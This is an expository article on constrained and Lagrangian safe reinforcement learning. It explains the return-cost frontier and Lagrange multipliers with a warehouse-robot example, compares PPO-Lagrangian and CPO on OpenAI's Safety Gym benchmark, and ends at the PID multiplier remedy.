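# Reward–cost trade-off curves in constrained and Lagrangian safe reinforcement learning

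## The constrained problem, its trade-off curve and the meaning of the slope

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains an agent to do a task well while keeping some kind of harm rare. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent such as a simulated robot acts step by step in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after every step. Training changes its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. The safe version also counts unsafe events, such as driving over a hazard, and limits their total. Keeping to the limit usually lowers the reward. Researchers measure this loss by training agents under different limits and plotting reward against unsafe events. A low point on the plot may mean that the task allows nothing better or that the training method failed to find something better. Telling these apart requires some theory about the best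 possible curve.

The agent's rule for acting is its policy, which assigns a probability to each available action in each state. The return of a policy is the total reward in an episode, averaged over episodes. Its cost is the total of the unsafe-event signal, averaged in the same way. The cost limit, written $d$, is the number that the cost must not exceed, and a policy that keeps to it is feasible. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) puts these pieces together. It has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward and one or more costs, and the problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

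$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_R$ is the return and $J_C$ the cost. The problem is much older than deep learning. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, studied it with computer networks in mind, where an operator might tolerate only so many system crashes. They worked with long-run averages per step, and other authors use discounted totals, in which later steps count for less. Under mild conditions the geometry is the same.

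### The frontier

Suppose a delivery robot has three routes across a warehouse. The detour has cost 0 and return 3, the middle route has cost 20 and return 8, and the shortcut has cost 50 and return 10. If the cost limit is 25 and the robot must always take the same route, the middle route is best. But the limit applies to the average cost, so the robot can choose at random before each episode, taking the shortcut one time in six and the middle route otherwise. Its average cost is then $\tfrac56 \times 20 + \tfrac16 \times 50 = 25$ and its average return is 8.33. Random choice helps more under a limit of 10, where splitting episodes evenly between the detour and the middle route gives an average return of 5.5, against 3 for the detour alone.

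$V(d)$ is the highest return achievable with a cost of at most $d$, and its graph is the return–cost frontier. In every CMDP, the frontier never falls as $d$ grows, because a policy that is feasible under a tight limit is also feasible under a looser one. It is also concave, meaning that each extra unit of allowed cost raises the return by no more than the unit before it. This is because tossing a weighted coin to choose between the best policies for two limits gives a cost of at most the weighted average of the limits and a return equal to the weighted average of the two returns. The best policy for the averaged limit must achieve at least that return.

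There is a wrinkle. A robot that tosses a coin before the episode has to remember the result, whereas a policy in the usual sense depends only on the current state. Occupancy measures deal with this. The occupancy measure of a policy is the share of (discounted) time that it spends in each state taking each action:

$$\nu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a),$$

with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these shares, so they are linear in $\nu$. Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) walks through the proof that memory is unnecessary. Given any policy at all, even one that tosses coins and remembers them, let a new policy choose action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\nu(s,a)/\nu(s)$, where $\nu(s)$ is the total share of time in $s$. The new policy has no memory, and its occupancy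 measure is identical to the old one, so its return and cost are too.

This turns the CMDP into a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly when the numbers of states and actions are finite and not too large. The unknowns are the shares $\nu(s,a) \ge 0$. One equation per state requires the time spent there to match the inflow from the starting distribution $\mu$ and from other states:

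$$\sum_a \nu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,\nu(s',a').$$

The cost limit adds one more inequality, $\sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,d$, where $c(s,a)$ is the cost of a single step. The objective is the same sum with the reward in place of the cost.

The solutions of finitely many linear equations and inequalities form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Plotting the cost and return of every point in it gives a polygon, so the frontier of a finite problem is a chain of straight segments. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) shows that, for long-run average costs, the corners of this chain are deterministic policies, which never randomise. Neighbouring corners of the polytope differ in the action taken in exactly one state, and the policies on the edge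 between them randomise only in that state. The probability of each action there generally differs from the share of time the mixture gives to the corresponding policy, because the two policies visit the state at different rates. Luo and Pappas give a closed-form formula for converting between the two.

A single cost limit requires very little randomness. Beutler and Ross proved that the optimal policy is either deterministic or chooses between two deterministic policies at each step with fixed probabilities. With $M$ constraints, according to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996), some optimal policy needs at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. Ruling out randomness entirely is mathematically unattractive. Szepesvári shows that checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies a set of constraints is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. He acknowledges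 that people may be reluctant to accept randomized decisions when someone must later account for them.

A frontier also depends on the distribution of starting states. In an ordinary decision process, one policy can be best from every starting state, but Szepesvári gives a two-state CMDP in which the best probability of staying put changes with the probability of starting in the left-hand state. If a benchmark changes where its episodes begin, its frontier may move even though the hazards and goals stay in place.

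### The slope as a price

The slope of the frontier is the return gained per unit of extra allowed cost. Between the detour and the middle route it is $(8-3)/20 = 0.25$. Between the middle route and the shortcut it is $(10-8)/30 = 1/15$, or about 0.067. Tightening the limit by one unit therefore lowers the return nearly four times as much at a limit of 10 as at a limit of 25.

| Cost limit | Best policy | Return | Slope |
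|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | detour in half the episodes, middle route in half | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| 20 | always the middle route | 8 | corner: 0.25 below, 1/15 above |
| 25 | middle route in five episodes of six, otherwise the shortcut | 8.33 | 1/15 |
| 50 | always the shortcut | 10 | corner: 1/15 below, 0 above |
| 60 | always the shortcut | 10 | 0 |

Most algorithms in the field reach the slope indirectly, by turning the limit into a penalty. The Lagrangian is

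$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

and the weight $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. For a given $\lambda$ the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, so maximising $L$ is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward "reward minus $\lambda$ times cost". Let $D(\lambda)$ be the maximum. For a feasible policy the subtracted term is zero or negative, so $L$ is at least the return, and $D(\lambda)$ is therefore never below $V(d)$. Every multiplier gives an upper bound on what the constrained problem can achieve. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ with the lowest bound.

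The multiplier that gives the tightest bound is the slope $\lambda^*$ of the frontier at $d$. Because the frontier is concave, the line with slope $\lambda^*$ that touches it at $d$ lies on or above it everywhere. Any policy with cost $c$ therefore has a return of at most $V(d) + \lambda^*(c-d)$. Subtracting the last term from both sides gives $L(\pi,\lambda^*) \le V(d)$. The bound at $\lambda^*$ is thus exactly $V(d)$, and no other multiplier gives a lower one.

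For the robot under a limit of 25, the three routes give $3 + 25\lambda$, $8 + 5\lambda$ and $10 - 25\lambda$. The maximum of the three is smallest at $\lambda = 1/15$, where $8 + 5\lambda$ and $10 - 25\lambda$ both equal 8.33. This matches the return of the coin-tossing policy. If the robot could not randomise, its best feasible return would be 8, but the bound would still be 8.33. The difference of 0.33 is a duality gap, which arises in this example only because the robot cannot randomise.

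At a corner of the trade-off curve, the multiplier is not unique. With a limit of exactly 20, every multiplier between 1/15 and 0.25 gives the same bound. Two well-trained agents may therefore have the same return and cost but multipliers that differ by a factor of almost four.

### Zero duality gap, and what a neural network changes

Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, showed that there is no duality gap for linear programmes over countably many states. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved the same for continuous states and actions, the usual setting in robotics. The result is not obvious, because return is not a concave function of the policy's action probabilities. Their proof uses occupancy measures, in which the problem is linear. The set of achievable measures is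 convex, which makes the frontier concave and the duality gap zero.

The theorem needs bounded rewards and Slater's condition, which requires some policy to have a cost strictly below the limit. No policy can meet this condition when the limit is zero and the cost cannot be negative. In the robot example, the gap is still zero at that limit, but all multipliers above 0.25 work equally well, and a rule that raises $\lambda$ whenever cost exceeds the limit can never lower it again because cost cannot fall below zero.

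Real agents are neural networks with finitely many parameters. Paternain and colleagues call a family of networks $\epsilon$-universal if, for any policy, some network in the family comes within $\epsilon$ of its action probabilities in every state. Measuring the difference as the total absolute gap between the two distributions, they bound the dual optimum of the network problem, $D_\theta$, by

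$$V(d) \;\ge\; D_\theta \;\ge\; V(d) - \bigl(B_0 + \lambda_\epsilon B\bigr)\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $B_0$ and $B$ bound the reward and the cost of a single step, and $\lambda_\epsilon$ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. The possible loss shrinks as $\epsilon$ does, and it grows with the length of the horizon and with $\lambda_\epsilon$, the marginal gain in reward per unit of extra allowed cost. An imperfect learner can therefore lose the most reward where the true frontier is steep, so a measured curve that drops sharply at tight limits may exaggerate a real drop.

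Their numerical example separates some of these effects. An agent must cross a grid by one of two bridges, under the constraint that it avoids the unsafe one with 99% probability. When an exact path-finding algorithm computed the best policy for each multiplier, the gap effectively vanished. When a single policy-gradient step replaced that algorithm, the gap shrank more slowly and only to a neighbourhood of zero. Coarser policies, which treated groups of grid cells as one, had larger gaps, and the coarsest never learned the task. Because the task was the same throughout, all of this loss comes from the learner.

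It is doubtful how far the bound covers the networks that people actually train, as Paternain and colleagues themselves point out. These networks usually output the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a bell-shaped distribution over actions, and this family of distributions is not universal. If the middle route passes to the left of a pillar and the shortcut to its right, the optimal policy steers left with probability five-sixths and right with probability one-sixth. No single bell curve can match that without also giving probability to steering into the pillar. Choosing at random between two trained networks would work, but researchers seldom evaluate agents that way.

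A zero duality gap also depends on knowing the environment's transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small counterexample in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in an interval and the policy is evaluated on the worst case. The gap is positive in this example and becomes zero when the interval shrinks to a point.

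### Why the right multiplier does not give the right policy

Zero duality gap means that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value, but it does not guarantee that training the robot on "reward minus cost over 15", with the multiplier fixed at $\lambda^* = 1/15$, will produce a policy that meets the cost limit. At this multiplier the middle route scores $8 - 20/15 = 6.67$ and the shortcut scores $10 - 50/15 = 6.67$, so both are optimal, and so is every mixture of the two. The mixture with cost 25 meets the limit exactly, but it scores the same as taking the shortcut every time, which has double the allowed cost. With a multiplier just above 1/15 the only optimum is the middle route, with cost 20, and just below 1/15 it is the shortcut, with cost 50. No fixed multiplier makes the cost-25 mixture the only optimum.

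The general reason, according to Szepesvári, is that a problem with one combined reward always has a deterministic optimal policy. Maximising that reward therefore cannot be enough if every deterministic policy is suboptimal in the CMDP. He compares this to playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays uniformly at random. Every strategy earns the same on average, but only uniform play is safe if the opponent can adjust.

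Beutler and Ross proved that return and cost never rise as $\lambda$ grows. In a finite problem they fall in jumps. The robot's cost is 50 for every multiplier below 1/15, 20 between 1/15 and 0.25, and 0 above that. A researcher who trained a perfect learner with a hundred fixed multipliers would therefore normally find only three points on the trade-off curve. Points on the straight lines between them can be reached only by randomising.

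A learned multiplier faces the same jump. The basic rule raises $\lambda$ when cost is above the limit and lowers it when cost is below:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\bigr),$$

with a step size $\eta$. Alternating this update with improvement of the policy is primal-dual training. Start the robot at $\lambda = 0$ with $\eta = 0.001$ and a limit of 25, and suppose that it always finds the best route for the current multiplier. It takes the shortcut three times while $\lambda$ climbs to 0.075, then the middle route twice while $\lambda$ slips to 0.065. From there it repeats a cycle of six updates: one on the shortcut, which lifts $\lambda$ to 0.090, and five on the middle route, which bring it back to 0.065. Over a cycle the average cost is exactly 25 and the average return is 8.33, which is the constrained optimum. Yet at no moment does the robot have the optimal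 policy. Whoever stops training and keeps the last one gets a cost of 20 or 50, depending on when they stopped.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this holds well beyond toy cases. If the multiplier keeps updating while the agent acts, the sequence of actions satisfies the constraints in the long run with probability one, and its average return is within a margin proportional to $\eta$ of the optimum. The theorem does not guarantee that the policy at any particular update is close to optimal. They also showed how slow learning makes the swings larger. In one of their simulations, a multiplier crossed its switching point at about update 382,000, but the policy changed only at about 390,000 because it had to relearn its behaviour by gradient steps. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime.

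Szepesvári attributes the oscillation to the relative speeds of the policy and multiplier updates. In his smallest simulation, with one state and two actions, the policy oscillated but converged to its optimum when it changed slowly and the multiplier changed quickly. With the speeds reversed, the policy kept swinging between its two extremes. He notes that nearly all CMDP learning papers that separate the speeds use a fast policy and a slow multiplier. Paternain and colleagues prove convergence for an algorithm of this kind, in which the policy adapts fully before each multiplier step. Their theorem shows that the value of the dual problem converges, which is compatible with a policy that keeps oscillating. Oscillation in a training log therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a bug, though control methods can damp it.

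### A limit is not a penalty

A fixed multiplier that keeps the cost under the limit can stop doing so when the rewards change. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the robot takes the middle route, and its cost of 20 is under the limit of 25. If the warehouse then doubles the reward for every delivery, the returns become 6, 16 and 20, and the slopes double to 0.5 and 2/15. With the same multiplier, the robot now takes the shortcut at a cost of 50. A cost limit of 25 would still allow the same amount of harm, because the multiplier would change with the task. Fixing the multiplier lets the amount of harm change instead. That amount can't be worked out from the multiplier beforehand, since it depends on the whole frontier, which is unknown until someone has trained the agents.

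Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the stronger claim that some constrained tasks cannot be expressed by any weighted reward. In their example, a monitoring agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability at each location solves the task. A weighted reward would give the agent 1 at the base and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ in the two regions. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves only half for the regions when they require two-thirds. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent goes to that region and stays there. If both equal 1, every policy is optimal,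 so the reward doesn't distinguish policies that solve the task from those that don't.

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Szepesvári thinks CMDPs directly contradict the narrow version of this hypothesis, in which one reward function suffices for any problem.

The inexpressibility argument is sound, but its practical importance is easy to overrate. With a well-chosen weight, the optimal policy does maximise the weighted reward, but other policies maximise it too. The loss from choosing one of those instead depends on how far apart neighbouring corners of the frontier are. For the robot, taking the middle route under a limit of 25 loses 0.33 of return. In a task with thousands of states, where neighbouring deterministic policies differ in a single state, the corners may be so close together that the loss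 is negligible. The loss is large in the monitoring job because its corners are extreme. For most engineering purposes, the argument about doubled rewards is a better reason to prefer a limit.

As a remedy, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose giving the policy the current multiplier as an extra input, training it for many multiplier values, and continuing to update the multiplier after training ends. In their test, the agent had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions, and all 100 runs met every requirement. Other researchers add the accumulated cost to the state instead. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a 2022 version by Sootla and colleagues that aims for compliance in practically every episode, not just on average, by setting the reward to minus infinity once the allowance is used up.

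### PPO-Lagrangian step by step

PPO-Lagrangian is the most common baseline in the field. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, while keeping each change to the policy small. An action's advantage is how much better than expected it turned out. PPO-Lagrangian estimates one advantage for reward, $A_R$, and another for cost, $A_C$, and adds a learned multiplier. Two code libraries, OmniSafe and SafePO, document it, each under the title *Lagrangian Methods*.

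1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of steps (20,000 in one of OmniSafe's example configurations), and the program records the average cost per episode.
2. The program moves the multiplier by the learning rate times the excess of that cost over the limit. If the result is negative, it sets the multiplier to zero, since a negative value would reward unsafe events.
3. It computes the combined advantage $(A_R - \lambda A_C)/(1+\lambda)$.
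4. PPO updates the policy with the combined advantage in place of the usual one, and the program refits the networks that predict future reward and cost.

OmniSafe's explanation puts the multiplier update after the policy update, while its list of function calls has the order given here.

Dividing the objective by $1+\lambda$ only rescales it, so the best policy for a given multiplier stays the same. The division also keeps the policy updates from growing with the multiplier. The weights on reward and cost always add up to one. They are 0.8 and 0.2 at $\lambda = 0.25$, for example, and close to 0 and 1 when $\lambda$ is very large.

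In SafePO, the choice of optimiser greatly affects the first multiplier update. The cost limit is 25, the multiplier starts at 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.035. After a batch with an average cost of 50, the plain rule would move the multiplier to $0.001 + 0.035 \times 25 = 0.876$. SafePO uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. Adam's first step is about as large as the learning rate, however far the cost exceeds the limit, so the multiplier rises only to about 0.036. In the warehouse example, the robot would switch to the detour at 0.876 but stay on the shortcut at 0.036.

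According to OmniSafe, a large initial multiplier or learning rate can leave the agent with low reward, and small values can lead to constraint violations. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) likewise describes Lagrangian methods as prone to weak constraint satisfaction and unstable oscillation. Reading the slope of the frontier off a training log can also mislead, because both libraries can normalise rewards and costs, and OmniSafe can standardise the advantages too. The multiplier then applies to rescaled quantities and must be converted back to give the slope in return per unit of cost.

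### Ways of reporting a result

The simplest report gives the final return and the final cost, usually averaged over the last part of training and over several seeds (repetitions of the run with different random numbers). Averaging over seeds can hide runs that exceed the cost limit. If five seeds end on the middle route and one on the shortcut, the mean cost is exactly 25, so the algorithm appears to meet its limit even though one seed in six produced a robot with twice the allowed cost.

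The cost rate is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of training steps. Suppose each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the cost per episode is 50 for the first half of training and 25 for the second. The final cost is 25 per episode, or 0.025 per step, but the cost rate is 0.0375. The cost rate matters if the agent learns in the real world, where accidents early in training do real harm. A user who trains in simulation and deploys only the finished policy cares about the final cost.

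Normalised scores make tasks with different scales comparable, but a policy's score depends on the convention used. One convention divides return by that of an agent trained without any limit, which gives the robot $5.5/10 = 0.55$ under a limit of 10. Another sets a low reference return to 0 and a high one to 1. If the detour is the low reference and the shortcut the high one, the same policy scores $(5.5-3)/(10-3) = 0.36$. Cost is commonly divided by the limit, so any value up to 1 is feasible, and the shortcut scores 2 under a limit of 25.

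## Safety Gym: what a single cost limit of 25 took from the return

In November 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with separate signals for reward and cost. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described the tasks and trained five algorithms on them, three of them with a cost limit of 25. On average, PPO-Lagrangian finished with 24% of the return that PPO earned without a limit. This is an average for one algorithm at one limit, so safety constraints may not reduce return by three quarters in general.

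### The tasks and the protocol

Each task places one of three robots in a cluttered arena. Point moves in a plane, with one motor for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels and must coordinate them even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it must learn both to walk and to navigate. In the Goal task, the robot moves to a marked spot, and a new spot then appears elsewhere. In Button, it presses the highlighted button among several, and in Push, it moves a box to a marked spot. Robots also earn small rewards for progress toward these targets.

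The clutter includes circles on the floor that the robot can enter but shouldn't, fragile vases, fixed pillars, buttons it shouldn't press and moving objects called gremlins. Level 0 has no clutter, so researchers can use it to check whether a robot can learn the task at all. Level 1 has some clutter and level 2 has a lot. Three robots, three tasks and two cluttered levels make 18 constrained environments. The layout changes at random before every episode, so memorising a route doesn't help.

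A step has a cost of 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a limit of 25 allows unsafe behaviour in 2.5% of steps on average. Sitting in a forbidden circle for 25 steps adds the same cost as 25 separate one-step collisions. Safety Gym users choose the limit themselves, and Ray and colleagues used 25 for every robot, task and level.

The Point and Car agents trained for 10 million steps and the Doggo agents for 100 million, with three seeds per task. Even a run that stayed exactly at the limit throughout would include 250,000 unsafe steps for Point or Car and 2.5 million for Doggo.

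### Results relative to unconstrained PPO

Two of the algorithms, PPO and TRPO, ignored cost. TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) is an older, related algorithm that explicitly limits how far each update can move the policy. Ray and colleagues also trained PPO and TRPO with a learned multiplier. The fifth algorithm was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a version of TRPO with a built-in cost limit.

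Ray and colleagues divided each return by PPO's final return on the same task and measured violation as a share of PPO's excess cost:

$$\text{violation} = \frac{\max(0,\; J_C - 25)}{J_C^{\text{PPO}} - 25},$$

with a safeguard against division by zero. If PPO ends a task with a cost of 125, a violation of 0.026 means a cost of 27.6, and 0.593 means 84.3. A run below the limit scores zero, so a cautious seed can't cancel out a reckless one.

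| Algorithm | Violation, all tasks | Return, all tasks | Return, level 1 | Return, level 2 | Return, Point | Return, Car | Return, Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.026 | 0.24 | 0.354 | 0.126 | 0.348 | 0.373 | 0.0 |
| TRPO | 1.132 | 1.094 | 1.127 | 1.061 | 1.436 | 1.158 | 0.688 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.018 | 0.331 | 0.509 | 0.153 | 0.565 | 0.374 | 0.054 |
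| CPO | 0.593 | 0.784 | 0.946 | 0.621 | 1.005 | 0.794 | 0.552 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit on average, but it is harder to tell how reliable they were from run to run. Each average covers 54 runs, so PPO-Lagrangian's 0.026 could mean that most runs slightly exceeded the limit, or that one run was as unsafe as PPO while many others stayed within it.

CPO kept most of the return and most of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that exceeds the cost limit below any agent that meets it. A Doggo agent that meets the limit with zero return would therefore rank above CPO's Doggo agent, which earned about half of PPO's return with slightly more excess cost than PPO.

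### How CPO computes an update, and why it failed here

CPO's poor performance was surprising because it was meant to keep cost near the limit throughout training. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as an alternative to primal-dual training, in which the multiplier starts to rise only after the cost exceeds the limit. CPO instead predicts how each update will change the cost before making the update.

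Let $x$ be the proposed change to the network's parameters. From a batch of episodes, the program estimates the gradient of the return, $g$, and the gradient of the cost, $b$. A matrix $H$ measures how strongly a parameter change shifts the action probabilities. The update solves

$$\max_x \; g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C + b^\top x \le d, \qquad \tfrac12\, x^\top H x \le \delta.$$

The first condition keeps the predicted cost within the limit. The second defines the trust region, which keeps the step small enough for these straight-line predictions to be reasonable. When both conditions bind, the solution is

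$$x = \tfrac{1}{\kappa} H^{-1}(g - \lambda b),$$

where $\kappa$ sets the length of the step and $\lambda$ is the multiplier on cost.

Suppose a policy has two parameters and a cost of 24 under a limit of 25, and each step has a maximum length of 1. Let $g = (4, 3)$ and $b = (2, 0)$, so only the first parameter affects cost. TRPO would take the step $(0.8, 0.6)$, raising the predicted cost to 25.6. CPO reduces the first component to 0.5, which brings the predicted cost to exactly 25, and raises the second to 0.87. The predicted gain in return falls from 5 to 4.6, and the multiplier for this update is 1.13. CPO calculates a new multiplier for the next update without using this one.

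If every step in the trust region is safe, $\lambda$ is zero and CPO behaves like TRPO. If no step is safe, CPO takes the step that should reduce cost fastest, regardless of reward. In either case, it then shortens the step if necessary until the batch estimates satisfy the conditions.

The prediction is imperfect partly because it uses the states that the old policy visited, and the new policy will visit others. Achiam and colleagues proved that, when an update solves the problem before the straight-line approximation, the new policy's discounted cost is at most

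$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon_C$ is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. With the values in their experiments, $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the second term is about 5,600 times $\epsilon_C$. A cost of 0 or 1 per step can add up to at most 200 at this discount factor, so once $\epsilon_C$ exceeds 0.036, the bound is higher than any possible total. Typical errors may be far smaller than this worst case, but the theorem gives little assurance in practice.

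Results were more encouraging in the 2017 experiments, where simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a safe strip, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO stayed close to the limit in every task. A primal-dual method with the same trust region usually met the limit by the end of training but could exceed it earlier. For example, an ant-like robot's cost stayed roughly within the limit until the robot learned to run at around iteration 350, then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

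This ranking reversed on Safety Gym, as OpenAI acknowledged in its release post, *Safety Gym* (2019). Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers, so hostility to CPO is an unlikely explanation. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation error and inferred that the new tasks were harder than those CPO had faced before. Achiam (2021) explained in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the cost prediction must have been wrong, because CPO kept the predicted cost within the limit but the actual cost exceeded it.

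Each CPO update starts from the latest cost estimate and tries to correct any excess, so a lasting violation requires recurring errors. This doesn't identify the source of those errors. In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) point to noisy estimates of the cost advantage. They add that the limit doesn't affect CPO's updates until the policy is already close to it. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) introduced a simpler algorithm that avoids inverting a large matrix and outperformed CPO on a set of control tasks, which is consistent with approximation error being the cause.

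Ray and colleagues also left the safety margin out of the Safety Gym version of CPO. In most of the 2017 experiments, CPO padded the cost it limited with a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. This padding removed almost all of the remaining error in those tests. CPO nearly met its limit without padding in 2017, so the omission probably explains only part of the much larger excess in Safety Gym.

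### Did safety cost three quarters of the return?

Doggo accounts for a third of the 18 tasks, and PPO-Lagrangian's return on those tasks was about zero. Without Doggo, the average return rises from 0.24 to 0.36 for PPO-Lagrangian and from 0.33 to 0.47 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

Doggo can very likely earn a return above zero under the limit. It learned to walk and earn high returns when trained with PPO, which ignores cost. If PPO's policy has a cost of 100 and a stationary Doggo has no return and no cost, then using PPO's policy in one episode out of four and staying still in the rest gives an average cost of 25 and a quarter of PPO's return. The true frontier at 25 must then be at least that high. A different cost for PPO's policy would change the fraction but not make it zero. The assumption that a stationary robot incurs no cost is weaker in the Button tasks, where a gremlin might hit it.

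Ray and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their own comparisons. Unconstrained algorithms could make Doggo walk, and constrained ones could handle several of the Point tasks, which don't require walking, but the constrained algorithms struggled to learn to walk safely. Later work supports this reading. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As et al., 2022) describes an agent that learns a predictive model of its environment and solved six Safety Gym tasks within the cost limit, including one with Doggo. Achiam's thesis also reports Doggo experiments with a better-controlled multiplier and a looser limit.

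On average, PPO-Lagrangian ended training with 24% of PPO's return, and its cost rate over the whole of training was 24.5% of PPO's. Parking an unconstrained robot in three episodes out of four would do about as well. TRPO-Lagrangian did much better on Point, where it kept 56.5% of the return at 27.4% of the cost rate. Both methods did worse on level 2, where PPO-Lagrangian kept 12.6% of the return at 19% of the cost rate, and TRPO-Lagrangian 15.3% at 19.5%. These comparisons are rough, because the cost rate covers all of training and the return only its end, and because Doggo lowers the level 2 figures. Still, they suggest that much of the loss in dense clutter came from the learners.

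Normalizing by PPO's return is also unreliable, because a better unconstrained baseline makes the loss from the constraint look larger. On the Point tasks, TRPO earned 44% more return than PPO with slightly less excess cost, so PPO was well below the frontier. Measured against TRPO instead of PPO, TRPO-Lagrangian's average return on Point falls from 0.565 to about 0.39, although its policies are the same.

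A limit of 25 is also stricter on some levels than on others. Unconstrained agents had higher costs on level 2, so meeting the limit there meant removing a larger share of their unsafe steps. The drop from 0.354 to 0.126 therefore reflects denser clutter, a larger cut in cost and perhaps a harder learning problem.

Results at a single limit can't show how steeply return falls as the limit tightens. The closest substitute is to connect the results of the three algorithms based on TRPO. On Point, return rises by 1.30 per unit of violation from TRPO-Lagrangian to CPO and by 0.69 from CPO to TRPO. On Car, the figures are 1.24 and 0.66. These slopes suggest a concave frontier that is steeper near the limit, but both would be wrong if CPO's point is far below the frontier. It could be, because CPO was trained to meet a limit of 25 and missed it, and nobody trained an agent to maximize return at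 the cost CPO reached.

Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and warned against treating the results as the best that each could achieve. The compliant agents' returns are therefore only a lower bound on the frontier at a cost limit of 25, and the benchmark doesn't establish that meeting the limit requires giving up three quarters of the return.

### The case for limits, and who writes the cost

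Ray and colleagues wanted constrained reinforcement learning to become the standard way to study safe exploration. In engineering, they argued, making a system safe means keeping it away from hazardous conditions, and a constraint expresses this directly. Their first objection to a fixed penalty, as in the warehouse example, was that nobody knows beforehand how much harm a given weight will allow. Results can also be very sensitive to the weight. In the 2017 experiments, the ant-like robot earned high rewards but incurred enormous costs with a penalty weight of 1, and failed to learn to earn any reward with a weight of 5.

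In its release post, OpenAI made the same argument using the example of a self-driving car that is fined for each collision. It said the designer should set an acceptable collision rate and let the algorithm adjust the fine. A limit also marks the point beyond which reducing harm further no longer matters much, and Ray and colleagues noted that ordinary multi-objective learning has no standard equivalent.

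Ray and colleagues also object that a fixed penalty does nothing to ensure safety during training. This supports constraints as a goal more than it supports the Lagrangian algorithms they tested. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such algorithms can break the limit while the multiplier adapts. Ray and colleagues conceded that standard learners without a model or a memory of past experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them.

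Critics of constrained learning object that somebody still has to write the cost function. If the designer forgets a kind of harm, or defines it badly, the agent can stay within its cost limit and still be dangerous. On this view, specifying what people want is still a problem, and constraints just move it from the reward to the cost function.

Ray and colleagues replied that methods for learning rewards from human feedback can learn costs too. They conjectured that separating what an agent should do from what it must not do makes safety requirements easier to learn and reuse. A reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another, but a cost for hitting a person applies to both jobs. The reuse argument is plausible, though none of their experiments tested it. Separating the two also doesn't help with harms that nobody thought to include. In Safety Gym's Goal task at level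 1, for example, the arena has one vase, and the robot can hit it without incurring a cost.

Achiam later called the benchmark's hazards crude and said that it tests learning procedures, not whether a system is safe to deploy. He still wanted to keep explicit safety requirements, which nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers have refined over decades, even though behaviour is difficult to specify. He proposed doing more of the specification work, with standard hazard analyses, datasets and tests for each field of use. He pointed out that even the best constrained algorithm won't make a question-answering system give reliable medical advice unless someone has first assembled correct medical data and a way to evaluate the answers.

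## Controlling the multiplier: oscillation in training and the PID remedy

PPO-Lagrangian may have lost some of its return on Safety Gym because of how it adjusts its multiplier. The warehouse robot's multiplier kept cycling because the robot jumped between routes. Neural networks change more gradually, but their training often cycles too. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) reported that in most Safety Gym environments, cost either oscillated or overshot the limit and settled slowly. They traced the problem to the multiplier update and borrowed a remedy from control engineering.

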